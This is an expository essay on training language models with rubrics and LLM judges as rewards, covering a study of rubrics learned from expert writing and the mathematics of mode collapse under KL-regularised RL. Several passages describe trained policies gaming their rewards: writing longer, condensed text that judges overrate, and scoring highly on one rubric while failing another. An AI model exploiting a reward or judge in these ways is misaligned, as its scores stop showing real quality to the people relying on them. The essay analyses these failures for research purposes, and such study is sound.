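Holistic grading was normal in many university subjects until the mid-1990s. Teachers moved away from it because it looked arbitrary and students couldn't see how a teacher had reached a grade. *Mark My Words*, a work on university marking, quotes the code of practice of Britain's Quality Assurance Agency, which told universities to publish clear guidance on assessment to reduce inconsistent marking and the impression of unfairness. Students who have the criteria can work towards them and can also dispute a mark.

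Skilled markers are less consistent than Sadler's argument might suggest. Bloxham, in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, lists unreliable marking among the well-documented findings of research on the subject. But Bloxham also warns that written standards are abstract, need individual interpretation and can mask differences between markers. Sharing criteria does not ensure that markers interpret them the same way, and the physicians who disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench verdicts had shared criteria.

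The biggest advantage of a rubric for training is probably that experts can correct it. When it ranks two answers wrongly, they can look for the line responsible and change it. A misranking is therefore evidence against that particular rubric, and is evidence against rubrics in general only if revision fails to fix the error.

Comparative judgement is meant to produce consistent marks while keeping the holistic view. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the statistics in the 1920s. Markers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, without written criteria, and a formula like Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a scale. A harsh marker and a lenient one can agree about which essay is better even if they would give different marks. The drawbacks are that the method needs a lot of comparisons and gives students a position on a scale without an explanation.

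Training a reward model on preferences is essentially comparative judgement on a very large scale. It depends on the judges in the same way, and developers now often use an LLM instead of human judges.

### LLM judges and published papers

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested LLM judges on writing for which an expert version already existed. They took computer science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion from each. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote the missing section at about the original length. A judge then assessed the new section and the original. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

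In the first test, each judge saw both versions without a rubric and chose the better one. Li and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the version shown first. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The test set apparently held 52 sections from 13 papers, so these percentages would correspond to 33 and 44 sections. On a sample that small, 33 is a fairly modest lead, though 44 is a large one.

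In the second test, a model used the rest of the paper to write a rubric for each missing section. Each rubric had four to six criteria with weights adding up to 1. The judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and a program took the weighted average and reduced it if the section was well over or under the target length. With these rubrics, the model's section scored higher than the original every time.

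The judges did worse with criteria than without them, as the flattening argument predicts. But the result is less encouraging for holistic grading than Sadler might hope, because the first judge was as free as any holistic marker to respond to the whole text and still usually chose the model's version.

Both tests count a preference for the model's version as an error, which assumes that the original was better. Li and colleagues chose the 13 papers by having Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's own model, rate the writing in 400 papers and keeping the top-rated ones. They don't report any test in which people compared these originals with the sections by Opus or GPT-5.6. Many published papers have clumsy introductions, so some of the judges' preferences may have been right.

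The human-written fiction in the same study is more clearly expert work, because it comes from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. It scored an average of 0.16 points higher than Muse Spark's fiction under the unrevised rubrics, which is close to a tie. The 100% result is therefore specific to sections of academic papers and to one way of writing rubrics for them.

### Why the rubrics favoured the models

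For the ordinary rubrics, the rubric writer was prompted to name the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey, and to avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. The resulting rubrics were long checklists of the paper's contents. A model that had just read the paper could fit nearly every item into its introduction, and Li and colleagues found that the winning sections often read like a condensed version of the whole paper.

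The human authors had left things out on purpose. Writers keep training details and exact results out of an introduction because later sections cover them, but on the checklist these omissions look like missing items. The judge also gave credit for smooth summary and surface polish, which models produce easily.

In preliminary tests with no length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher because of the extra length, so Li and colleagues set a target length in the main experiments.

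The instruction to be specific was standard advice and had worked for Gunjal and colleagues in medicine and science. The task probably explains the difference. A medical answer is worse if it omits the warning signs of a bleed, so a list of required content captures much of what matters, whereas much of the skill in writing an introduction is choosing what to leave out.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

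To address this, Li and colleagues revised the criteria until the human writing ranked first. They call the revised criteria expert-aligned rubrics, and they call training on them RL-XAR. The method needs no new expert labels because it uses published work as examples of what should score well.

They revised the instructions for writing rubrics, so that one improvement would carry over to every paper. The loop ran as follows.

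1. A model writes a rubric for each of 32 sections from eight training papers, following the current instructions.
2. A judge scores the human original and a model's version on each rubric. The average human score minus the average model score is the gap.
3. A second model, the optimiser, reads the current instructions, the average scores and a list of the sections with the worst gaps first. The list includes the judge's one-line reasons.
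4. The optimiser rewrites the instructions to widen the gap, "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A word limit forces it to merge criteria instead of piling them up.

The optimiser was never given the papers or the competing sections, which made trivial giveaways of machine text harder to exploit. It was also never given the results for the validation set, 20 sections from five other papers. In the main run, Muse Spark wrote the rubrics and the sections and did the judging, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was the optimiser.

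On the validation set, the gap between the average human and model scores (human minus model) started at −4.2, turned positive at the fourth iteration and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Li and colleagues also report that the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three quarters of the change in the gap came from marking the model down. The final scores differ by only 2.3 and may therefore come from a later iteration than the peak. Even the improved rubrics gave the human originals only half marks. The peak is also slightly inflated because it is the best of several readings on five papers.

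The revised instructions are almost the reverse of the original ones. They tell the rubric writer to put the most weight, 35 to 40%, on whether a section includes only what belongs there, and they include the heading "Omission Is a Virtue". One minor detail that belongs elsewhere in the paper caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10. Some of the rules go too far. For example, they forbid exact results in an abstract, although medical journals generally expect the main numerical results there. Rules like this may distinguish these 13 papers from Muse Spark's versions without being good writing advice.

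In a further check, the revised rubrics favoured human sections over GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers with high-quality writing, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. This order is expected if the rubrics measure quality and not just whether a human wrote the text. However, the study used a model to rate the papers' writing, so the check also depends on how accurate those ratings are.

The revision's success counts against the strong form of Sadler's claim, since preset criteria recovered a ranking that the holistic judge had missed. But the new criteria require more than checking facts, such as whether a section mentions a dataset. One criterion now reserves full marks for a section that is "surgically selective", which takes a good reader to decide. The revision has therefore moved much of the difficult judgement from the rubric back to the judge, and weak judges can't make it. The next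 table gives the gap between human writing and Muse Spark's when four judges applied rubrics from the same optimiser.

| Judge | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

Qwen3.5-27B, the much smaller of the two Alibaba models, did adequately on the paper sections, where the rubric mostly required it to spot misplaced details. But on stories and encyclopedia articles, it ranked Muse Spark's writing above the human authors' even with the revised criteria.

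When the rubric writer could read the expert's hidden original section, the validation gap grew from 1.79 to 2.49 with GPT-5.6 as judge. Gunjal and colleagues had found the same advantage for rubrics written from reference answers.

### Training on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with the larger Qwen model as the judge. The paper task used about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. For stories, the model read about 2,500 words of an old novel and wrote the next 300. For Wikipedia, it wrote a section of a highly rated article from the article's title and the section heading.

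For testing, GPT-5.6 replaced the judge used in training. Scores are relative to the human original, which counts as 10.

| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before RL-XAR | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

A fairly small open model beat every commercial model in the comparison on papers and stories. On Wikipedia it improved a little but beat only Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 2.9. The other commercial models stayed well ahead, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge used in training.

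The story result is less impressive than it looks because the model was trained and tested on the same rubrics, with only the judge changed, and the other models had not been trained on those criteria. The score shows that the model learned what the rubrics reward, but not whether it now writes better fiction than Claude.

The paper task had a stricter test. Li and colleagues learned three successive sets of rubrics, each aimed at the model's faults at that stage. They trained on the first two, kept the third for evaluation, and counted each writer's lowest score of the three. On the third set, the trained model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. This is the study's fairest evidence of improvement, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the third set may still favour the trained model because it was also learned by comparison with that model.

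The scores between rounds show that gains from a single rubric can be narrow. After training on the first set alone, the model scored 11.0 on that set, better than the human originals, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training brought it back to 10.4. GPT-5.6 scored 11.5 on the second set without this training, so some machine text ranked above human writing even under rubrics learned from human writing.

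People made very few of the judgements. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, Li and colleagues preferred the trained model's sections to the original Qwen model's by 16 to 2. For stories, the count was 19 to 1. They knew what the introductions to their papers should contain, but they had also designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. The human judges compared the trained model only with the untrained one, the weakest opponent in the story table, and not with Claude or the human originals.

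### What experts call slop

Li and colleagues call the writing they want to remove "slop", a popular word for poor machine-made text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to pin the word down. They asked 19 people who work in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define it, and grouped the answers into three themes with seven codes:

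- Information utility covers density (how much a text says for its length) and relevance.
- Information quality covers factual errors and bias.
- Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic sentences), coherence and tone.

Relevance came up most, in nine of the 19 answers. Factual errors and repetition came up in seven each.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. The editors first said whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages and gave each passage a code. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that Shaib and colleagues could compare their judgments.

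The editors agreed on the yes-or-no question about as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. A measure better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor. The editors agreed much more on where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked.

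The editors mostly saw the same weak passages but disagreed on how many, or which kinds, make a text slop. The number of marked passages still correlated with the verdict (0.63). Factual errors and poor structure counted most in answers to queries, while irrelevance, thin content and the wrong tone counted more in news, so a single set of weights for both kinds of text would misrepresent the editors' judgments.

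This supports part of the case for rubrics. The editors agreed more on separate, concrete faults than on one overall verdict, and discussing the coding guide had not brought their verdicts together. But the codes didn't capture everything the editors responded to. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the verdict from features that a program can count, sentence structure worked better than vocabulary or standard quality metrics. They suggest that readers react to syntax without being able to say so. The advantage was small and the best prediction was only moderately accurate, so this is no more than a hint that the editors' taste has an unspoken part.

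LLM judges given the same guide were far more lenient than the editors. GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%, compared with about a third for the editors. The models' agreement with the editors was also near zero, but that is weak evidence when the editors don't agree with each other. The difference in rates is better evidence because it is in the same direction for all three models.

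When given one code at a time, GPT-5 instead found a fault in 80% of articles, close to the editors' 82%, and was usually right about which articles contained one. But it mostly marked different words from the editors, and it marked 374 passages to their 135. A reward that counted faults might look well calibrated overall while penalising the wrong sentences. A much smaller model fine-tuned on the editors' markings located the passages about twice as well as GPT-5, so expert examples helped here too.

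### Showy fiction and untrained raters

Some of the sharpest criticism of machine writing comes from people who read a lot of it for pleasure. In the essay *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized DeepSeek R1's stories for their "eyeball kicks", Allen Ginsberg's phrase for images that make a reader stop and stare. In one story, a woman's shadow comes loose from her feet and coils up under the kitchen table. Another critic, Coagulopath, listed recurring features such as echoes, whispers, heartbeats and shadows, and the pairing of abstract nouns with tangible things.

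The criticism suggests how such prose may arise. Suppose that a rater with no training in fiction has a minute to choose between two openings. A strange image sounds literary at once, while restraint or a slowly built character takes pages to appreciate. The rater picks the image, and training the model on such choices makes these images more common. Each choice is reasonable by itself because the device can work the first time, but the rater doesn't see it repeated across dozens of stories.

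This is an argument about incentives, and the examples are handpicked. The essay has no blind ratings, and outsiders don't know how much of R1's style came from human raters, a reward model or text written by other models. Lay readers may also tire of the tricks sooner than critics assume, which experiments with lay and expert readers could test. Still, the essay identifies a weakness in judging texts one at a time, which would affect an LLM judge just as much. Stories from Qwen3.5-27B without further training had the same fault, such as a simile in which air hangs over a table "like a warm cloth".

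Readers of this fiction also complain that it is all alike. One commenter on Mills's newsletter described being sent through "the Whispering Woods with Elara" again and again. The same commenter gave R1 the prompt that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used to show off an experimental fiction model, and got back nearly the same story. The match is striking for a single attempt, and no judge of individual texts would detect this kind of similarity between models.

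### Misranking and loss of variety

Poor ranking and loss of variety are separate faults. A judge that overvalues broad, fluent introductions pushes a policy towards them, but there are many different ways to write one. Even a judge that agreed with an expert on every pair could train a policy to give the expert's favourite answer every time. The studies of judges show that rewards can favour worse answers, but they don't measure how similar the outputs become.

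Li and colleagues come closest to measuring this in a side experiment on their stories. Training on the rubrics raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human passages, and made semicolons almost ten times as common. A second reward, from a program that compared twelve such features with the human text, reduced the average to about 20 words. The judge's rubric score was 8.2 with or without this correction, although most readers would notice the difference.

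In that experiment, sentence lengths within a story became more varied, with the standard deviation rising from 6.4 to 14.8 words, but the share of distinct words fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. All of these figures describe one story at a time, so a policy could match the human averages while writing the same story for every prompt. GRPO already generates sixteen continuations of each passage, and comparing them with one another before and after training would measure any loss of variety directly.

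## Theory: why optimising one score narrows outputs

Training on one score can leave a policy repeating one answer. To explain why, researchers work out the policy that perfect training would produce. The variety of its answers depends on how their scores differ, how common each answer was before training, and the weight β on the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability and R(y) for the reward. With the KL penalty written out, the objective is

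J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) )

and the policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

The proof takes one substitution. Rearranging the second formula gives R(y) = β log( π*(y)/ref(y) ) + β log Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this form to argue that this kind of training is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximising a score.

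The formula for π* starts from ref(y), the probability of answer y under the reference model, so an answer with zero probability there keeps zero probability whatever its score. The factor exp(R(y)/β) gives more weight to answers with higher scores, and it grows faster with the score when β is smaller. Dividing by Z, the sum of ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

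Z cancels when one compares two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ ref(A) / ref(B) ] · exp( (R(A) − R(B)) / β )

In the earlier example of the mother who hit her head, answer A scored 10/10 on the rubric and answer B scored 8/10, although the physician preferred B. Suppose the reference model wrote A and B equally often. The table shows how the 0.2 gap between their scores affects the best policy.

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A |
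|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 485 million to 1 | over 99.9999% |

At the lower values, one missing criterion almost eliminates the answer the physician would have chosen. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a score gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

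The comparison also shows that the policy makes a rare answer as likely as a common one when the rare answer's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. An answer 1,000 times rarer needs 0.69 more points at a β of 0.1, but only 0.07 at 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two groups of good answers, which scored 0.75 and 1.0. The better group was about 6.7 times rarer under the reference model, so by the formula the policy should switch to it when β falls below about 0.13. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering β can therefore help a rare answer, but only if it scores higher than the common ones.

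### From a 60% majority to 98% of answers

With a reward model, the gap between two scores comes from people's choices. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when people disagree. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The fitted score gap is then log(0.6/0.4), the 0.41 given earlier. The best policy divides this gap by β and takes the exponential, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/β:

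π*(A) / π*(B) = [ ref(A) / ref(B) ] · (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of answer A are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives answer A about 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimal policy, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid this narrowing.

| Judges who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
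|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

Slocum and colleagues say that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, the range covered by the last two columns. The exact figures assume that developers use the reward model's scores unchanged. Halving every score, for example, has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β.

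The same calculation works for more than two answers if we use the share of people who like each answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 20% choose education and training. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the policy would recommend a higher minimum wage about 25,000 times for each time it recommended education and training.

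Optimisation amplifies trivial preferences in the same way. If 51% of judges prefer one of two synonyms, the best policy at a β of 0.01 uses it 98% of the time, even though no judge had a strong opinion about the word. Slocum and colleagues connect this with the words that became far more frequent in academic papers after ChatGPT's release. The calculation fits that pattern, but the reference model could also have produced those words unusually often before any preference tuning.

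In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", in which the policy almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. They mainly argue that a better reward model can't prevent it, because training under a KL penalty distorts the 60–40 split even if the scores reproduce it exactly. They propose replacing the penalty with one based on the policy's own entropy, so that the best policy would give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time.

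*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the best policy gives every answer some probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few answers. The proof is correct, but the probability can be so small that an answer almost never appears. In the 80% row of the table, at a β of 0.1, a user would have to ask about a million times to see the minority's answer.

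Whether amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. If a question has a right answer and 60% of judges find it, a policy that gives that answer 98% of the time is more reliable than the individual judges, much as a majority vote would be. Slocum and colleagues accept this. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. The fitted scores don't distinguish error from real differences in taste, so training amplifies both.

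### Controlling variety separately

The KL penalty has two parts, which Slocum and colleagues separate:

−β · KL(π ‖ ref) = β · (entropy of π) − β · (cross-entropy of π with ref)

The entropy term rewards variety, here among whole answers instead of single tokens. The cross-entropy is high when the policy writes answers that the reference model finds improbable. A single β controls both, so a developer who lowers it to let the reward count for more also weakens the incentive for variety. In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the entropy has its own weight α, and β applies only to the cross-entropy. The best policy becomes

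π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( R(y)/α )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary formula. If β stays at 0.1 and α rises to 0.2, the majority of 60% gets 88% of the answers instead of 98%. At an α of 1 it gets 60%, provided the reference model is indifferent. Raising α also flattens the reference model's own preferences. At an α of 0.2, an answer that was nine times as common as another under the reference model counts as only three times as common.

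SPL resembles raising the temperature, but it flattens the distribution over complete answers, whereas ordinary temperature flattens the choice at every token. At the token level, small risks add up over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing some. SPL preserves the ranking of complete answers by probability, so gibberish stays near the bottom.

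In their main experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL at different values of α with DPO at different temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Sampling methods that cut off the least likely tokens were more competitive, but SPL beat all of them on six of the nine pairings.

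In sample two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model's stories kept naming the doctor Amelia and giving her an ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, the names and relatives varied more, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. The SPL stories had different doctors and relatives and mostly stayed readable, though one included a stray character called Brenden.

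Variety also helped on the hardest grade-school maths problems. Each model had 128 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. SPL solved 10% more problems than standard DPO, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, as expected when the most likely method is usually right.

Quality still fell as α rose, and the best results came from values of α well short of proportional representation. The quality evidence also came from automatic scores, including those from a reward model and from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Some of the diversity measures used the same judge, and Slocum and colleagues noticed that these measures rated the most garbled sets of answers as less diverse. Those diversity scores are therefore hard to interpret at high temperatures.

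### Answers with equal scores

When two answers get exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose that a rubric either accepts or rejects a short story, and that the reference model writes the following mixture.

| Kind of story | Reference model | Best policy as β approaches 0 |
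|---|---|---|
| Accepted, familiar plot | 30% | 93.75% |
| Accepted, unusual plot | 2% | 6.25% |
| Rejected | 68% | 0% |

Dymetman calls the distribution in the last column the filtered model, because it is the original model with the rejected answers removed. Of all the policies that write only acceptable stories, it is the closest to the original. Without a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail reward does not depend on this closeness, so a policy that always wrote the same acceptable story would earn the same maximum reward as the filtered model.

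A coarse rubric therefore doesn't by itself reduce variety among the answers that pass. Unusual good stories become about three times as common, because all the accepted stories share the probability that the rejected ones lose. But they remain 15 times rarer than the familiar ones. Further training towards this target wouldn't change that, because giving every good story full marks leaves their relative frequencies as they were before RL.

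Adding criteria to a rubric or using finer scales lets the judge recognise differences that an expert cares about, but it also breaks ties, and the exponential then magnifies every difference in score. A reward model can return any number, so it almost never gives two answers the same score. On this theory, a reward that makes finer distinctions leaves less variety among good answers unless β rises with it.

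When answers tie on score, the best policy keeps the reference model's imbalance between them but doesn't add to it. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another way the objective is "designed" to collapse. That wording is too strong, though they are right that the objective does nothing to correct the imbalance. They also show that switching to forward KL, which measures the divergence in the other direction, doesn't help, although many researchers expect it to preserve more variety. It changes the formula for the best policy, but tied answers still keep their old proportions.

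To get equal proportions, a developer has to give rare good answers a higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which follows from the catch-up calculation above. It sets a threshold for a good answer, takes the most common good answer in the batch as an anchor, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

R(anchor) + β · log( ref(anchor) / ref(y) )

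The extra term exactly offsets the rarity of y, so the best policy gives all good answers equal probability. On open-ended chat prompts, the forward-KL version of MARA raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.62. Embedding distance was 0.193 for both methods, below the untrained model's 0.220, so MARA didn't restore variety on that measure. MARA also offsets rarity for any answer that passes the threshold. If the judge is unreliable, some of those answers may be rare because they are bad.

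### How training breaks ties

If ties were exact and training reached the best policy, a pass-or-fail reward would not change the variety among correct answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, gave every correct solution the same reward, and wrote programs to identify which solution a model had found. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL methods on five kinds of task, the chance that two correct answers to a problem used different solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so on as few as 22.

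The simplest explanation for narrowing outside such tasks is that real scores are seldom exactly equal. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) makes this objection to analyses that rely on ties. If a judge slightly favours longer answers, it scores otherwise tied answers differently, and training magnifies the difference. The effect of random noise depends on whether it repeats. If a judge gives an answer 0.81 on one reading and 0.79 on the next, the errors average out and the best policy stays the same, although individual updates may go in the wrong direction. If the judge always gives one of two equally good answers 0.01 more, the best policy at a β of 0.001 favours it by about 22,000 to 1. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which acts much like lowering β on the prompts where the judge's scores differ little.

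Scores in the graph-colouring test were exactly equal, so something in the training process must also narrow outputs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the path that training takes, using a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable parameter. If p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the average), then the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

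d/dt log( p_A / p_B ) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

When A and B earn the same reward, their advantages both equal a, and the right-hand side becomes a · (p_A − p_B). This is positive when A is more common than B and both answers are better than average. A appears in more samples, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common.

For example, suppose a policy gives good answer A 30% of the time, equally good answer B 20% and a bad answer 50%. A starts out 1.5 times as common as B. Solving the equation shows that when 90% of answers are good, A is about 2.2 times as common. At 99% it is 4.8 times as common, and at 99.9% about 13 times. A and B earn the same reward throughout, so the average reward would have risen just as high if the ratio had stayed at 1.5.

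This result depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the objective has a single best policy, in which the ratio is still 1.5. Sinha and colleagues reasonably describe the penalty as opposing the pressure to collapse, but their claim that collapse is inevitable applies only without it. This matters in practice because some recent training recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, and a very small penalty weight β only weakly pulls the policy back towards the original proportions.

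Sampling also works against rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples, and the policy gets no direct reinforcement for it from those groups. As the answer becomes rarer, its average effect on the updates shrinks towards zero. A good answer can therefore disappear by chance early in training and then be very unlikely to return.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this explanation by storing one example of each correct solution that the model had found and continuing to train on all of them equally. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary training had reduced the chance of two different correct solutions to 0.004. Training for 50% longer raised it only to 0.013, and using groups of 24 answers instead of 16 raised it to 0.008. With the stored solutions, it was 0.376, and the model also solved more problems. This is good evidence that the loss comes largely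 from training only on the policy's current answers. However, storing just one solution per problem produced more than half of the gain, so repeating past successes helped even without balancing several of them.

In the number experiment, outputs narrowed even with a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2" in the right format, so the best policy would have kept the model's original mixture of the two. They repeated the training at different penalty strengths (β). All but one of the runs without MARA collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Many of the MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

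Dymetman suggests that outputs also narrow because a real model may be unable to represent the best policy. A model can easily learn one acceptable answer, because it only has to predict the next token of a fixed text, but reproducing the right proportions among thousands of acceptable answers is much harder. If β is small and the model cannot reproduce those proportions, the highest-scoring policy it can represent is likely to repeat a few safe answers.

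To illustrate this, Dymetman used a tiny model that writes three symbols from the set 0, 1 and 2 and succeeds if the first and last match. Nine sequences succeed, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't check the last symbol against the first. It succeeds most reliably by repeating one symbol. At a β of 0.2, it wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and at 0.1 it wrote 000 alone 97% of the time. In the filtered model, the six successful sequences that mix symbols, such as 010, would have had about 49% of the probability. Large language models are far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. But even with enough memory to represent the filtered model, the toy model still collapsed at small values of β, because the strong early push towards success sent training in the wrong direction.

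### Raters who prefer familiar text

Ties can also break in a consistent direction. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to process. If Q(y) is the true quality of an answer and t is the strength of the bias, the reward that raters provide is

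R(y) = Q(y) + t · log ref(y)

Here the reference model's probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + t/β) · exp( Q(y)/β )

Training with an unbiased judge keeps equally good answers in their reference proportions, but the bias raises those proportions to a power greater than 1. If t and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and familiar stories that were 15 times as common as unusual ones become 225 times as common. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the power to 3 and the ratio to 3,375. Even a weak bias can therefore remove most of the variety that training with an unbiased judge would preserve.

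Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness separately. When two answers to the same prompt had equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the one that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimated bias was about 0.6 with each of two base models.

The 0.6 estimate can't go directly into the formula because it uses average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Helpfulness ratings are also on a different scale from a reward model's scores. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The one to which a language model assigns higher probability may be better organised or easier to follow, and raters would then be right to prefer it. People favour probable text beyond what correctness explains, but we can't tell from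 the data how much of that preference is bias.

The explanation fits the complaints about familiar fiction better than it fits the criticism of DeepSeek R1's showy images, which raters seemed to like because they were striking. The two criticisms can be compatible, since a rater may like a strange image within a conventional story, and a once-unusual image becomes typical of a model after enough training.

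Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that training has concentrated the model on the most typical response to each kind of request. The most typical response to a request for one joke is one particular joke, but a typical set of jokes with probabilities should cover more of the range that the model learned from its original training text. In creative writing, they found that the method increased diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety in their tests. The increase was larger for more capable models.

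The result suggests that much of the lost variety is still present in the model but hard to reach with an ordinary prompt. It is weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the loss, because the same prompt could help whatever the cause. When a model writes five jokes in one reply, it also has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them, which separate requests don't allow. The probabilities it writes are part of the generated text, so they need not match how often it would produce each joke.

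### Supervised fine-tuning and other prompts

The formula for the best policy starts from the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain variety lost during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had already made one kind of story 15 times as common as another, and both kinds earned the same reward, the best policy would preserve that ratio.

When the fine-tuning data contain one example answer per prompt, the loss is lowest if the model gives that answer with certainty (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*). If the data contain several answers to the same prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve variety only if the examples contain it. In practice, training stops well before the model has memorised every example, and its effect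 on new prompts depends on how the model generalises.

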